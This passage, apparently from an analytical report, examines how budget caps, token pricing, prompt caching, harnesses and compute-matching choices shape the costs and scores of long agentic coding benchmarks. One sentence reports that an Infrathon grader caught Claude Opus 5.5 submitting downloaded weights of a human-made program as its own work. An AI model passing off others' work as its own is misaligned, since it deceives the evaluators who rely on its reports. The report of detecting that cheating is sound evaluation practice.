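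Besides money, the project needed good tests and a capable model. Carlini wrote and improved the tests throughout. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he built a test that compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new one, so that each agent could work on different files. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one, but it could not handle large real projects. Carlini gives no costs for those attempts.

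By the end, more work was improving the compiler only slightly. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to remove several limitations but did not fully succeed. The compiler still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the code it produces runs more slowly than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. At that point, a better model would probably have helped more than a higher budget.

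Anthropic has since reported a bigger project, a prototype operating system that more than 1,000 agents under Claude Fable 5.2 built in eight days (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). The article gives no cost, so the project is of little use for judging budgets.

### The least that a success can cost

Part of the third statement is true by definition. If a system never solves a task for less than some minimum amount, its budget curve for that task is zero below that minimum. The claim that the minimum for large programs is well above the usual caps needs evidence.

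A $5 cap is almost certainly too small for gotree. It would have covered 2% of the $251 run, or about 17 minutes of the 14 hours if spending was even. It is also a twentieth of the low end of the $100 to $400 range. A run might cost less than these actual runs did, but the price of output tokens sets a lower limit. At ten tokens a line, 16,000 lines are 160,000 tokens. Desai and colleagues list Opus 4.7 at $25 per million output tokens, so writing a program of that length once, with no mistakes, would cost $4. That would leave $1 for reading the documentation, trying out the original program and running tests.

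The same calculation shows that the minimum in dollars depends on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $0.87 per million output tokens, so it could write the same amount of code for 14 cents. A $5 cap that rules out Opus 4.7 might still let DeepSeek succeed, if DeepSeek is capable enough. More capable models can also need fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks. The phrase "however capable the model is" therefore goes too far, because capability and price both affect the minimum.

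Success also seems to become possible fairly abruptly as the budget rises. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that, on a given task, the number of tokens needed to succeed varies within a narrow range on a logarithmic scale. A benchmark's overall curve can still rise smoothly, because different tasks become solvable at different budgets. One of AISI's own tests, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, shows this kind of threshold. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

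McFadyen and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared one long attempt with ten short ones with the same total budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, the ten attempts did better only once the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, or 2.3 to 3 million each. With smaller budgets, the short attempts apparently ended before they could make enough progress.

When a cap is below the minimum cost of solving any task with any model, all models score zero and the scores do not show which model is better. Most benchmarks mix cheap and expensive tasks. Suppose a model solves 24 out of 100 tasks with a $5 cap, and only 30 of the tasks can be solved at that price. The model solved 80% of those 30 tasks, but its 24% score gives no information about whether it could solve the other 70 with a larger budget.

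A zero under a low cap leaves the model's ability unknown, so it also gives no reason to think that the model would have succeeded with more money. Long tasks offer more chances to fail. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* assumes that a task succeeds only if every step does, so an agent with a one in 1,000 chance of failing each step would complete a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time. Real agents can repair many of their mistakes by taking more steps, but eight of the 25 MirrorCode programs never had a perfect run even with very large budgets.

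### Experiments that varied the budget

The most direct test is to give the same system different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI did this with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts per task with a high token limit, and the team used the same logs to work out the results for lower limits. The table shows the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual limit (or the top of its usual range) to the experiment's limit. The last column divides that gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

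| Benchmark | Budget in tokens | Gain in percentage points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
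| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets beyond the usual limits would improve scores little on the two software benchmarks. The data support this for SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, however, the total gain is small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. Scores there rose nearly as much per doubling of the budget as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the 10 million limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

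The usual limits on these software benchmarks are already high by the standards of a few years ago, and most of the improvement comes below them. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%, a gain that an evaluator who stopped at 1 million would have missed. Going from 16 million to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro would have added almost nothing.

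Larger budgets helped more on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. On simulated attacks against whole networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Runs with the 50 million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI adds that results from METR suggest such gains may not extend to all software tasks.

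None of these experiments used tasks the size of gotree. SWE-Bench Pro tasks are changes to existing programs, so the levelling off of results at 16 million tokens is weak evidence of how much an agent needs to write a new one. Epoch AI has used different token limits for MirrorCode, but it changed the set of programs and languages at the same time and warns against comparing the scores directly. The evidence that whole programs need large budgets comes from the cost of successful runs and from the trend across shorter tasks. A controlled comparison at $5, $50 and $500 would be more convincing.

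Some evidence on very long runs comes from a different kind of problem. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems that have no final answer, such as speeding up GPU code. A program scored every version the agents submitted, so the team could track their progress throughout a run.

Liu and colleagues compared this progress with what an agent gains by simply making many independent attempts and keeping the best. If one group contains ten attempts and another contains one, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to be in the larger group. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points. If each attempt uses the same number of tokens, repeated attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem.

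Several agents gained faster than that early in a run. Later all of them gained more slowly, though they kept improving up to 100 million tokens. Once they had slowed, starting afresh would have used the tokens better than continuing. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355.

Diminishing returns like these are a stronger reason to divide a large budget differently than to reduce it. The ten short sessions did worst, even though each had 10 million tokens. When a program has to pass every test, each new session must be long enough to reach a working version, unless it can build on files from earlier sessions, as Carlini's agents did.

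### Expensive runs that fail

Desai and colleagues ranked the SWE-Marathon runs within each task by token use and divided them into fifths. The fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. This might suggest that larger budgets waste money.

An agent stops when it solves a task but carries on when it is struggling, so failed runs can use more tokens than successful ones even if a larger budget helps. Suppose 100 runs each have a cap of 20 million tokens. Thirty succeed within 5 million, ten more succeed between 5 and 20 million, and sixty fail at the cap. The failed runs used the most tokens, yet a 5 million cap would have reduced the number of successes from 40 to 30.

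Agents often use more tokens when they fail than when they succeed. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight of their models solved with 100 that none solved, and the models generally used more tokens on the unsolved tasks. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. In SWE-Marathon's task of moving a robot-control program from one machine-learning library to another, the median passing run used 2.2 million tokens and the median failing run used 9 million.

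The SWE-Marathon ranking also mixes 13 combinations of harness and model that use very different numbers of tokens. The median run with GPT-5.5 used 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex, so dividing the runs into fifths partly sorts them by harness. If each fifth had about 260 runs, the percentages correspond to roughly 29 and 22 passes, a gap small enough that chance could easily produce it.

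High spending within a run is still a warning sign. Bai and colleagues also ranked each model's four runs on the same task by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and in the more expensive runs the models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. An evaluator could reasonably stop a run when the model keeps repeating itself, but a low cap on every run would also stop productive ones.

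### Agents that stop before the money runs out

A higher cap can't help an agent that stops on its own before reaching it. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) defines budget utilization as the number of model calls a run makes divided by the number it is allowed, and recommends reading it alongside the score.

Runs on SWE-Bench Pro rarely use up a large budget. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, agents could submit as many answers as they liked. When agents received no feedback on whether an answer was right, the harness ended 92% of SWE-Bench Pro runs because the agent had submitted three equivalent answers in a row. Only 8% used up their tokens, compared with 34% on Terminal-Bench. The harness may have stopped a few agents that would eventually have tried something else.

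But early stopping depends partly on the harness. Carlini observed that Claude tends to solve part of a large problem and then wait for further instructions, so his harness started a new session whenever one ended. Liu and colleagues resumed any agent that stopped before 100 million tokens, and the solutions kept improving over the full range. On large tasks, a harness that ends the run when the agent first stops can limit the result just as a low cap does. Raising the cap without changing such a harness would be a poor test of whether a larger budget helps.

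### What cheap tests can still rank

Large budgets make it expensive to repeat a test. A full run of LoopsBench can cost $11,354, according to *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*. That would pay for 17 complete runs of SWE-bench Verified at $1.29 per task, the cost for the top-ranked model on Vals AI's page. Desai and colleagues say a full set of SWE-Marathon runs costs tens of thousands of dollars, and they recommend the benchmark for occasional use. A developer checking whether this week's version of an agent is better than last week's will learn more from hundreds of cheap runs than from three expensive ones.

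Tests with small budgets can rank models well on tasks that fit within those budgets, but the rankings are less reliable for predicting performance on much larger tasks. Newer models in AISI's tests gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low token cap can make two models look closer than they are.

A longer time budget can even reverse a ranking. Liu and colleagues compared agents with human contestants on a programming contest problem that rewards gradual improvement. The agents led at first but levelled off within a day, while the top ten humans kept improving for several days and overtook them. The agents would have ranked ahead in a test that ended after a few hours.

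## Counting what a run costs

The cost of a run is a sum:

cost = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + cache writes × their price + output × its price + machines + graphics processors + grading

Fresh input is text the provider processes in full. Cached input is text the provider processed recently and can reread from storage at a discount. A cache write is input the provider processes and stores for later requests. Output is everything the model generates, including reasoning the provider may not show.

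Published costs usually cover only the tokens, and many apply the fresh price to all input. The cost of the machine is small for a short task but can be substantial for a long one. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $0.08 per hour for a session on the company's agent service, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists $0.48 for 20 minutes of a container (an isolated virtual computer) with 16 GB of memory. Machine time for a 15-minute bug fix would cost 2 cents at Anthropic's rate and 36 cents at OpenAI's. For the $2,600 MirrorCode run, which lasted 19 days, it would cost $36 and $657.

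Small surcharges also increase the cost of a run. Both companies charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, and both add 10% to token prices when customers require processing in a particular region.

### Prompt caching

Because of context replay, most of a long run's input is text the provider has already processed. With prompt caching, the provider stores that processed text for a while and charges less for it when the next request begins with the same text.

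Anthropic charges 1.25 times the fresh price to write text to a cache that lasts five minutes, and twice the fresh price for one that lasts an hour. OpenAI uses the same two write multipliers for GPT-6 Astra, but its caches last 30 minutes and 12 hours. Reading cached text costs a tenth of the fresh price on most Claude models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.1. The write price replaces the fresh price, so caching soon saves money. With a five-minute cache and a one-tenth read price, sending the same text twice costs 1.35 times the fresh price of sending it once, compared with 2 times without caching.

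Slow tests can cancel the saving from caching. Suppose an agent using Opus 5.5 has a conversation of 200,000 tokens and runs a test suite that takes ten minutes. A five-minute cache expires during the wait, so the next request has to write the whole conversation to the cache again, which costs $1. Reading it from a live cache would have cost 4 cents. Over 100 such test runs, the difference is $96. A harness can avoid this by using the one-hour cache, which raises the price of writing new tokens from $5 to $8 per million.

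Caching also requires the beginning of the conversation to stay the same. A harness that edits an old step loses the discount on everything after the edit. SWE-agent shortened older outputs, which made the conversation smaller but could make each step more expensive with today's caches. Compaction also loses the discount, but only once per summary.

### A run of 100 million tokens

The table shows what a hypothetical run of 100 million tokens would cost without caching and with two prices for cached input, GPT-6 Astra's $1 per million tokens and Fable 5.1's $0.25. Fresh input costs $10 per million tokens and output costs $50. Output is 0.5% of the total, the same share as in SWE-Marathon, and with caching, 95% of the input comes from the cache.

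| Part of the bill | No caching | Cached input at $1 | Cached input at $0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $995.00 for 99.5 million tokens | $49.75 for 4.975 million | $49.75 for 4.975 million |
| Cached input | None | $94.53 for 94.525 million | $23.63 for 94.525 million |
| Output | $25.00 for 0.5 million | $25.00 for 0.5 million | $25.00 for 0.5 million |
| Total | $1,020 | $169 | $98 |

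These totals leave out the extra charge for cache writes. If the harness stores all the new input in the cheaper kind of cache, both cached totals rise by about $12, to $182 and $111. The longer-lasting kind adds about $50 to each instead.

Caching raises output's share of the cost from 2% to a quarter when cached input costs $0.25. If the share of input that comes from the cache fell from 95% to 80%, the $98 run would cost $244.

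Short sessions understate how much caching saves in a long run. In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.71 without caching and $0.53 when 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, a saving of about a quarter. In the 100-million-token run, caching saves 83% to 90% before cache-write charges, because nearly all the tokens are repeated input.

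Long requests can also cost more per token. According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, a request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice the usual rate for input and cache use and 1.5 times the usual rate for output. The higher rates apply to the whole request. If every request in the example were that long, the $169 run would cost $326. A harness that compacts the conversation at 250,000 tokens would avoid the surcharge. Anthropic charges the same rates at any request length for Claude 4.6 and later models.

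The example's prices are already out of date because newer models have been released. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists $8 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for fresh input and output but $0.20 for cached input. Before write charges, the example run would cost $98 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $79 with Fable 5.2, a difference that comparing only fresh-input and output prices would miss.

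Cache-write prices are easy to miss because launch announcements often omit them. OpenAI lists the cache-write price for its newest top model, $10 per million tokens, on *Compare models*, a page for developers. Anyone planning a long run should check all four token prices on the provider's own pages shortly before starting.

### The same model in two harnesses

SWE-Marathon's price list omits cached prices because providers have different rules for cache reads, writes and storage, and because OpenRouter may send requests to different companies. This is reasonable for a table covering models from seven developers, but the omitted discount is large. The benchmark's 36.3 billion input tokens would have cost $181,500 at Claude Opus 4.8's fresh price of $5 per million, but $18,150 at its cached price of $0.50. Neither figure is an estimate of the actual bill, which involved many models and a mixture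 of fresh and cached input.

Token use also depends heavily on the harness. GPT-5.5's use differed twelvefold between Codex and Terminus 2, and Claude Opus 4.7's differed fivefold, with a median of 21.9 million tokens in Claude Code and 4.4 million in Terminus 2. Desai and colleagues therefore recommend reporting token use for each combination of model and harness. An average for the model alone would hide most of the variation.

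A harness that uses five times as many tokens does not necessarily cost five times as much. Suppose Claude Code gets 95% of its input from the cache and Terminus 2 gets none. The Opus 4.7 run would then cost about $16 in Claude Code and $22 in Terminus 2, ignoring charges for output and cache writes. If both harnesses cached the same share of their input, Claude Code would cost five times as much. Comparing costs therefore requires each harness's cached share of input as well as its token total.

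### Cost per run, per solve and per additional solve

Cost per run is total spending divided by the number of runs. Cost per solve is the same total, failed runs included, divided by the number of solved tasks. For repeated attempts at one task, cost per solve equals the cost per run divided by the solve rate. If a run costs $100 and succeeds 30% of the time, the cost per solve is about $333.

The cost of each additional solve compares two systems. If system B costs more than system A and solves more tasks, it is

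(cost of B − cost of A) / (tasks solved by B − tasks solved by A).

This tells a buyer what the extra successes cost, which an average over all successes cannot do.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes enough data to calculate all three. Fifteen models had up to three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks, such as repairing a climate-data pipeline or reimplementing three Python libraries. In 30 of the tasks, the agent has to reproduce the behaviour of an existing scientific or engineering program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, with credit for partial progress, and counts as solved if the score is at least 0.95.

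Running the whole suite cost about $285 with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra. These are estimates from token counts and list prices, with no discount for cached input. The last column of the table compares each model with the one in the row above.

| Model | Cost of the suite | Tasks solved | Cost per solve | Cost of each additional solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | $285 | 15 | $19 | |
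| Kimi K3 | $2,471 | 17 | $145 | $1,093 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5,205 | 32 | $163 | $182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $30,581 | 37 | $827 | $5,075 |

Li and colleagues report that Astra cost $838 per solve. That figure is consistent with a total of 36 solves, the number they found by checking every half hour. The main ranking lists 37.

Kimi K3 costs slightly less per solve than GPT-5.6 Sol, at $145 against $163, but it solves only two more tasks than hy4 and costs nine times as much to run. Moving from hy4 to Kimi K3 adds $2,186, or $1,093 for each extra solve. Moving from hy4 to Sol adds 17 solves at $289 each.

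The $5,075 for each of Astra's additional solves is based on a net gain of five, because Astra solved six more of the reconstruction tasks than Sol but one fewer of the other tasks. A buyer whose work resembles the reconstruction tasks would get more for the money than the table shows, while a buyer with other work might get nothing.

Most of the cost difference between Astra and Sol comes from their token prices. Astra used 39.4 million tokens per task and Sol used 33.5 million, but Astra's tokens cost about $10 per million on average and Sol's about $2. The figures are also inflated because they leave out the cache discount. If 95% of Astra's input had come from the cache at $1 per million, its run of the suite would have cost roughly $4,700 before cache-write charges. A discount would have lowered Sol's cost too, so the cost of Astra's additional solves depends on the cache rules for both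 models.

### Easy tasks and a low cost per solve

Hy4's $19 per solve is not the expected cost of solving a typical task in the suite, because Hy4 failed on 62 of the 77 tasks and might fail on some of those at any budget. A system that solves only easy tasks can have a very low cost per solve, especially if its tokens are cheap or it stops early on hard tasks. Suppose one agent spends $1 on each of 100 tasks and solves the ten easiest, while another spends $30 on each and solves 60, including those ten. The first agent costs $10 per solve and the second costs $50, but the first fails on 50 tasks that the second solves.

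The choice of tasks can also change the cost per solve, even if the agents stay the same. Li and colleagues' suite includes 24 tasks that none of the 15 models solved. Astra spent an average of $664 on each task it failed to solve. If it averaged the same on those 24, removing them would cut its cost per solve from $838 to about $400. Adding easy tasks would also lower it. Costs per solve from two benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of which agent is cheaper.

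In this benchmark, between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved. The rule for ending a run explains much of this. When an agent reports that it has finished, the harness tests the work and, if it fails, tells the agent to continue. A run therefore ends early only if it succeeds. Astra's solved tasks cost $101 on average, less than a sixth of the average for its unsolved tasks.

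Astra first submitted its work as finished after a median of seven minutes, and it made an average of 24 such submissions on each task it never solved. Accepting only the first submission would have made failed runs much cheaper, but would probably have reduced the number of tasks solved.

In the same data, a solve cost an average of $90 in the first hour of a run and $708 in the third. Across all models, the first hour produced 58% of the solves with 18% of the spending, while the third produced 21% of the solves with 51% of the spending. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to context replay and note that a cache discount would narrow the gap.

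One expensive model, Astra, also strongly affects the $708 figure. It accounts for more than half of all spending, but 34 of its 36 solves came in the first hour, so its later hours added a lot of cost and almost no solves. Assuming Astra's spending followed the same hourly pattern as the other models', a third-hour solve by the other 14 would cost about $330. But stopping after an hour would have lost most of the solves by slow models such as hy4, whose median solve took 121 minutes.

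### Graphics processors and grading

On some tasks, tokens are only a small part of the cost. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had agents speed up or otherwise improve the software that trains and runs AI models. Of its 25 tasks, 11 concern single operations and allow 12 hours, and 14 concern larger components or whole systems and allow 24 hours. Six models attempted every task once on Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs), and the 150 runs used more than 10,000 GPU-hours in total.

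If every run lasted its full time, the agents worked for 2,808 hours in total, and each of those hours took more than 3.5 GPU-hours on average. Judging can take up many of the GPUs. In a task about deciding which parts of a language model's stored context to keep, the agent had one GPU and the judge had seven. The agent could test its code on 63 texts, but the judge used 1,812. Reserving all eight GPUs for 24 hours takes 192 GPU-hours, of which 168 are for the judge. At an illustrative rent of $2 per GPU-hour, one run costs $384 before the cost of tokens, and $336 of that is for the judge's GPUs.

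A run can reserve far more GPU-hours than it uses. The judge's GPUs are idle between submissions, and the agent's GPU is often idle while the model generates text. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, agents spent 48% to 76% of each run waiting for the model. Several runs could share one judge, which would reduce the hours reserved without changing any score, although agents might then wait longer for results. A report should state whether its GPU-hours are reserved or used.

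Grading can also involve model costs. In Infrathon, GPT-6.1 Sol reviews each submission for broken rules before the judge runs it. It rejected one in which Claude Opus 5.5 had downloaded the weights of a human-designed program and submitted them as its own. Desai and colleagues used an AI agent to operate the interfaces of some SWE-Marathon product clones, such as the copy of Slack, and an AI judge to check the logs of all 1,300 runs for cheating. They also did pilot runs, typically three for each candidate task, and used an agent to search for ways to cheat. These are costs of building the benchmark and should not be counted in the cost of a run, but a group planning its own benchmark needs to budget for them.

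Infrathon also gives an idea of how much additional hours improve results that are measurements, such as speed, instead of a pass or fail. The second half of each run doubled the GPU bill, which was poor value in a typical run but very good value in some. The best score improved in the second half of 135 of the 150 runs. Among runs with a positive score at halfway, the median gain was only 3.05%, but 33 gained more than 10%.

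Hu and colleagues also compared one long run with the best of four shorter runs that used the same number of GPU-hours in total. On average, the best short run reached 77.3% of the long run's performance on the two system-level tasks in that comparison and 102.6% on the two single-operation tasks. Even with equal GPU-hours, the total cost can differ, because a longer conversation can make a long run's tokens more expensive.

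### What a reader needs to recompute a cost

A published dollar total goes out of date when prices change. A reader can update it only if the report lists separate token counts for fresh input, cached input, cache writes and output. SWE-Marathon's logs record input, cached and output tokens for each run, so a reader can recompute every charge except the one for cache writes.

The label "input" does not always cover the same tokens. Desai and colleagues include cached tokens in SWE-Marathon's input count, so adding them again would count them twice. In an example usage record from Anthropic, the input field shows 105 tokens, while separate fields show 7,123 tokens read from the cache and 7,345 written to it. A script that read only the input field would miss more than 99% of the input. Output counts can also be incomplete. Hu and colleagues report 36.39 million output tokens across their 150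 runs, but that figure covers only visible text and leaves out hidden reasoning, so it is too low for calculating a bill.

The date of the prices matters even if the model has not changed. According to OpenAI's price list, promotional pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol was available until 30 November 2026. Li and colleagues' cost estimates are from October, so the same Sol runs may cost more in December. Researchers should also state whether they used standard prices, since OpenAI halves the price of GPT-6 Astra for slower processing and doubles it for faster responses.

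A record of a run needs the harness's version number as well as its name. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session instead of relying on repeated summaries. OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. Two Codex runs with the same model, a month apart, could then use different numbers of tokens because the default had changed. Desai and colleagues log the exact version of the harness and of the agent software for every run, so later researchers can at least tell whether either has changed.

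A cost report should include failed runs in the total and list discarded runs separately. Li and colleagues reran tasks after finding faults in the benchmark, and kept only the clean attempts. Their figures are a fair guide to what the corrected benchmark costs, but the project cost more because the figures leave out the discarded attempts. The SWE-Marathon runs that crashed before the agent did anything used few or no tokens, but the machines still cost money.

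Exclusions can also affect a comparison between models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. Nine tasks are too few to explain a twentyfold difference in cost unless their costs were extreme, but they could matter much more in a close comparison. Recomputing the cost of a run that used a fallback model would require separate token counts for each model, since the two have different prices.

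## Matching compute between systems

Matching compute means comparing systems with one measure of resources held equal, and the choice of measure can decide which system looks better. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, with a limit of 90 minutes per task. Five of the models are listed below, with costs at list prices and no cache discount.

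| Model | Tasks solved | Million tokens per task | Minutes per task | Dollars per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 28.3% | 8.91 | 74.9 | 10.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.2% | 4.16 | 72.9 | 21.00 |
| MiniMax M3 | 6.5% | 20.20 | 90.0 | 6.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.5% | 14.45 | 83.6 | 6.19 |
| Hy3 | 2.2% | 25.33 | 176.1 | 3.62 |

GPT-5.5 used about a fifth as many tokens as MiniMax M3 but cost more than three times as much. Which model an equal limit would hold back therefore depends on whether the limit is on cost or tokens. If both models had a limit of $6 per task, GPT-5.5 could use only about 1.2 million tokens, less than a third of its average. If both had a limit of 4 million tokens, MiniMax M3 would have a fifth of its average.

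### What each measure can answer

Giving each system the same dollar budget shows a buyer which one does the most for the money. But prices include the provider's margin and discounts, so the result can change even when the models don't. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of OpenAI's o3 model has fallen by 80% since its release. At the launch price, a $10 budget would have bought a fifth as many o3 tokens as it did after the price fell.

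Matching tokens shows which system makes better use of the text it reads and writes, and price changes don't affect the result. The comparison is misleading when the models differ in size, because a large model does far more arithmetic per token than a small one and so gets more compute under the same limit. Expensive models also tend to look better by this measure. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best choices relative to its token use on three of eight benchmarks, but relative to its cost on only one.

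Counting arithmetic operations comes closest to measuring compute itself, and it suits tests of whether a new design or training method makes better use of the same hardware. A common estimate is two operations per token for each active parameter (an internal number the model uses to process that token). Companies rarely publish parameter counts for their leading models, so outsiders usually can't do the calculation. Operation counts are also a poor guide to price. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) describes a chart in which the company Mistral used active parameters as a stand-in for cost. The chart put Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B about level with Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

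Matching hours shows what each system can finish by a deadline, but server speed affects the result. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard leaves out completion times because its hundreds of parallel machines hit provider rate limits that an ordinary user would not reach. A stated time limit may also not apply equally to every system. Hy3's average of 176 minutes in the table is nearly twice the official limit, so probably either its runs had more time or the recorded time included something besides work.

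Matching the number of attempts tests whether a method gets more out of each attempt, but attempts can use very different amounts of compute. On HumanEval, Kapoor and colleagues compared published agents with a simple baseline that asked a model for new code up to five times, with more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests. No published agent was significantly more accurate than the baseline. One agent, LATS, which explores several solutions before it answers, cost over 50 times as much. Both LATS and the baseline produce one answer per problem, so a count of answers would treat them as equal.

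The evaluator can also fix a score and compare how much compute each system used to reach it. This suits claims about efficiency, but the result depends on the score chosen, and the comparison is impossible if one of the systems never reaches it. Systems may reach a low target by solving only the easy tasks, on which a system that uses little compute can look far more efficient than it would on hard ones.

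### One improvement stated two ways

Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) published enough data in *FC-SWE* to apply several of these measures to the same systems. They trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to fix bugs. One copy learned by GRPO, a common method in which the model attempts each task several times and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. The second copy, called FC-SWE, also practised trying again after seeing why its first attempt had failed.

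The original model and both copies then worked on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. After a failed attempt, the harness restored the project and started a new attempt, giving the model the failed patch and some of the test output. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average tokens per task, including tokens from failed attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Original model | GRPO | FC-SWE |
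|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9% for 2.36 million | 38.9% for 1.96 million | 41.7% for 1.89 million |
| 2 | 36.3% for 4.06 million | 48.5% for 3.29 million | 52.8% for 3.15 million |
| 4 | 48.1% for 6.98 million | 57.2% for 5.36 million | 60.7% for 5.08 million |
| 8 | 58.0% for 11.60 million | 64.5% for 8.78 million | 67.9% for 8.20 million |
| 11 | 61.1% for 14.51 million | 67.3% for 10.96 million | 70.7% for 10.17 million |

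With one attempt per task, GRPO training raised the solve rate by 11 percentage points. With two attempts, the trained model solved 48.5% of tasks using 3.3 million tokens per task, while the original model took four attempts and 7.0 million tokens to reach 48.1%. The gain from training is therefore 11 points when both models get one attempt, or about half the tokens when they have nearly equal solve rates.

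The gap in points also depends on the budget. At eleven attempts it was only 6.2 points, but the original model had used a third more tokens because it failed more often and so needed more attempts. With roughly 11 million tokens each, the GRPO copy solved 67.3% and the original 58.0%, a gap of 9.3 points. Tokens are a better measure here than in most comparisons, since all the versions are the same size and do about the same arithmetic per token. Token totals are still a poor guide to processing time, because reading a token is much faster than writing one. Liufu and colleagues estimate the time by assuming a server that reads 15,500 tokens a second and writes 145.

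The 11-point gain comes from first attempts, so it doesn't depend on retries, but the saving in tokens does. The benchmark's hidden tests graded every attempt, and the harness used the results to decide whether to retry and the test output to guide the next attempt. A programmer with a new bug usually has no such tests, so the saving might not carry over to ordinary work.

This retry method also suited FC-SWE better than the other two. The original model and the GRPO copy recovered from fewer failures when they were given their failed patch and the test output than when they started afresh. The GRPO copy fixed 15.7% of its initial failures with feedback and 18.6% without it, while FC-SWE fixed 19.0% with feedback and 17.0% without. If each used its better retry method, the GRPO copy would solve about 50.3% of tasks in two attempts instead of 48.5%, and FC-SWE's lead would shrink from 4.3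 points to 2.5.

None of these figures include the compute used for training. The GRPO copy trained for about 65 steps, with 128 attempts per step. If each attempt used 2 million tokens, about as many as in the tests, training used almost 17 billion tokens in total. Saving 3.7 million tokens per task would offset that after about 4,500 tasks, or later if the calculation included the compute needed to update the model.

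### Repeated attempts and pass@k

If a system solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 30%, five attempts give 83%.

The formula applies to a single task, and it gives inflated results when p is an average over many. With the original Qwen model's 27.9%, it predicts that four attempts would solve 73% of tasks, but the model solved 48.1%. The gap is probably mainly because some tasks are much harder than others, though the attempts also weren't independent, since each received feedback on the last. If the model solved half of the tasks 55.8% of the time and never solved the rest, its average would still be 27.9%, but four independent attempts would solve 48.1%. The real differences between tasks must be less extreme, since the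 model eventually solved 61.1%.

Even an accurate pass@k overstates what a user gets if there is no way to tell which attempt is correct. The 83% is the chance that at least one of five patches is correct, but a user who picks one at random has only a 30% chance of getting a correct patch.

Imperfect tests help only up to a point. Suppose the user's own tests accept every correct patch and a fifth of the wrong ones, and the user keeps the first patch that passes. If each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a correct patch, it has a 14% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. Only 68% of the accepted patches (30 out of every 44) are correct, however many attempts the agent makes, while pass@k approaches 100% as k grows.

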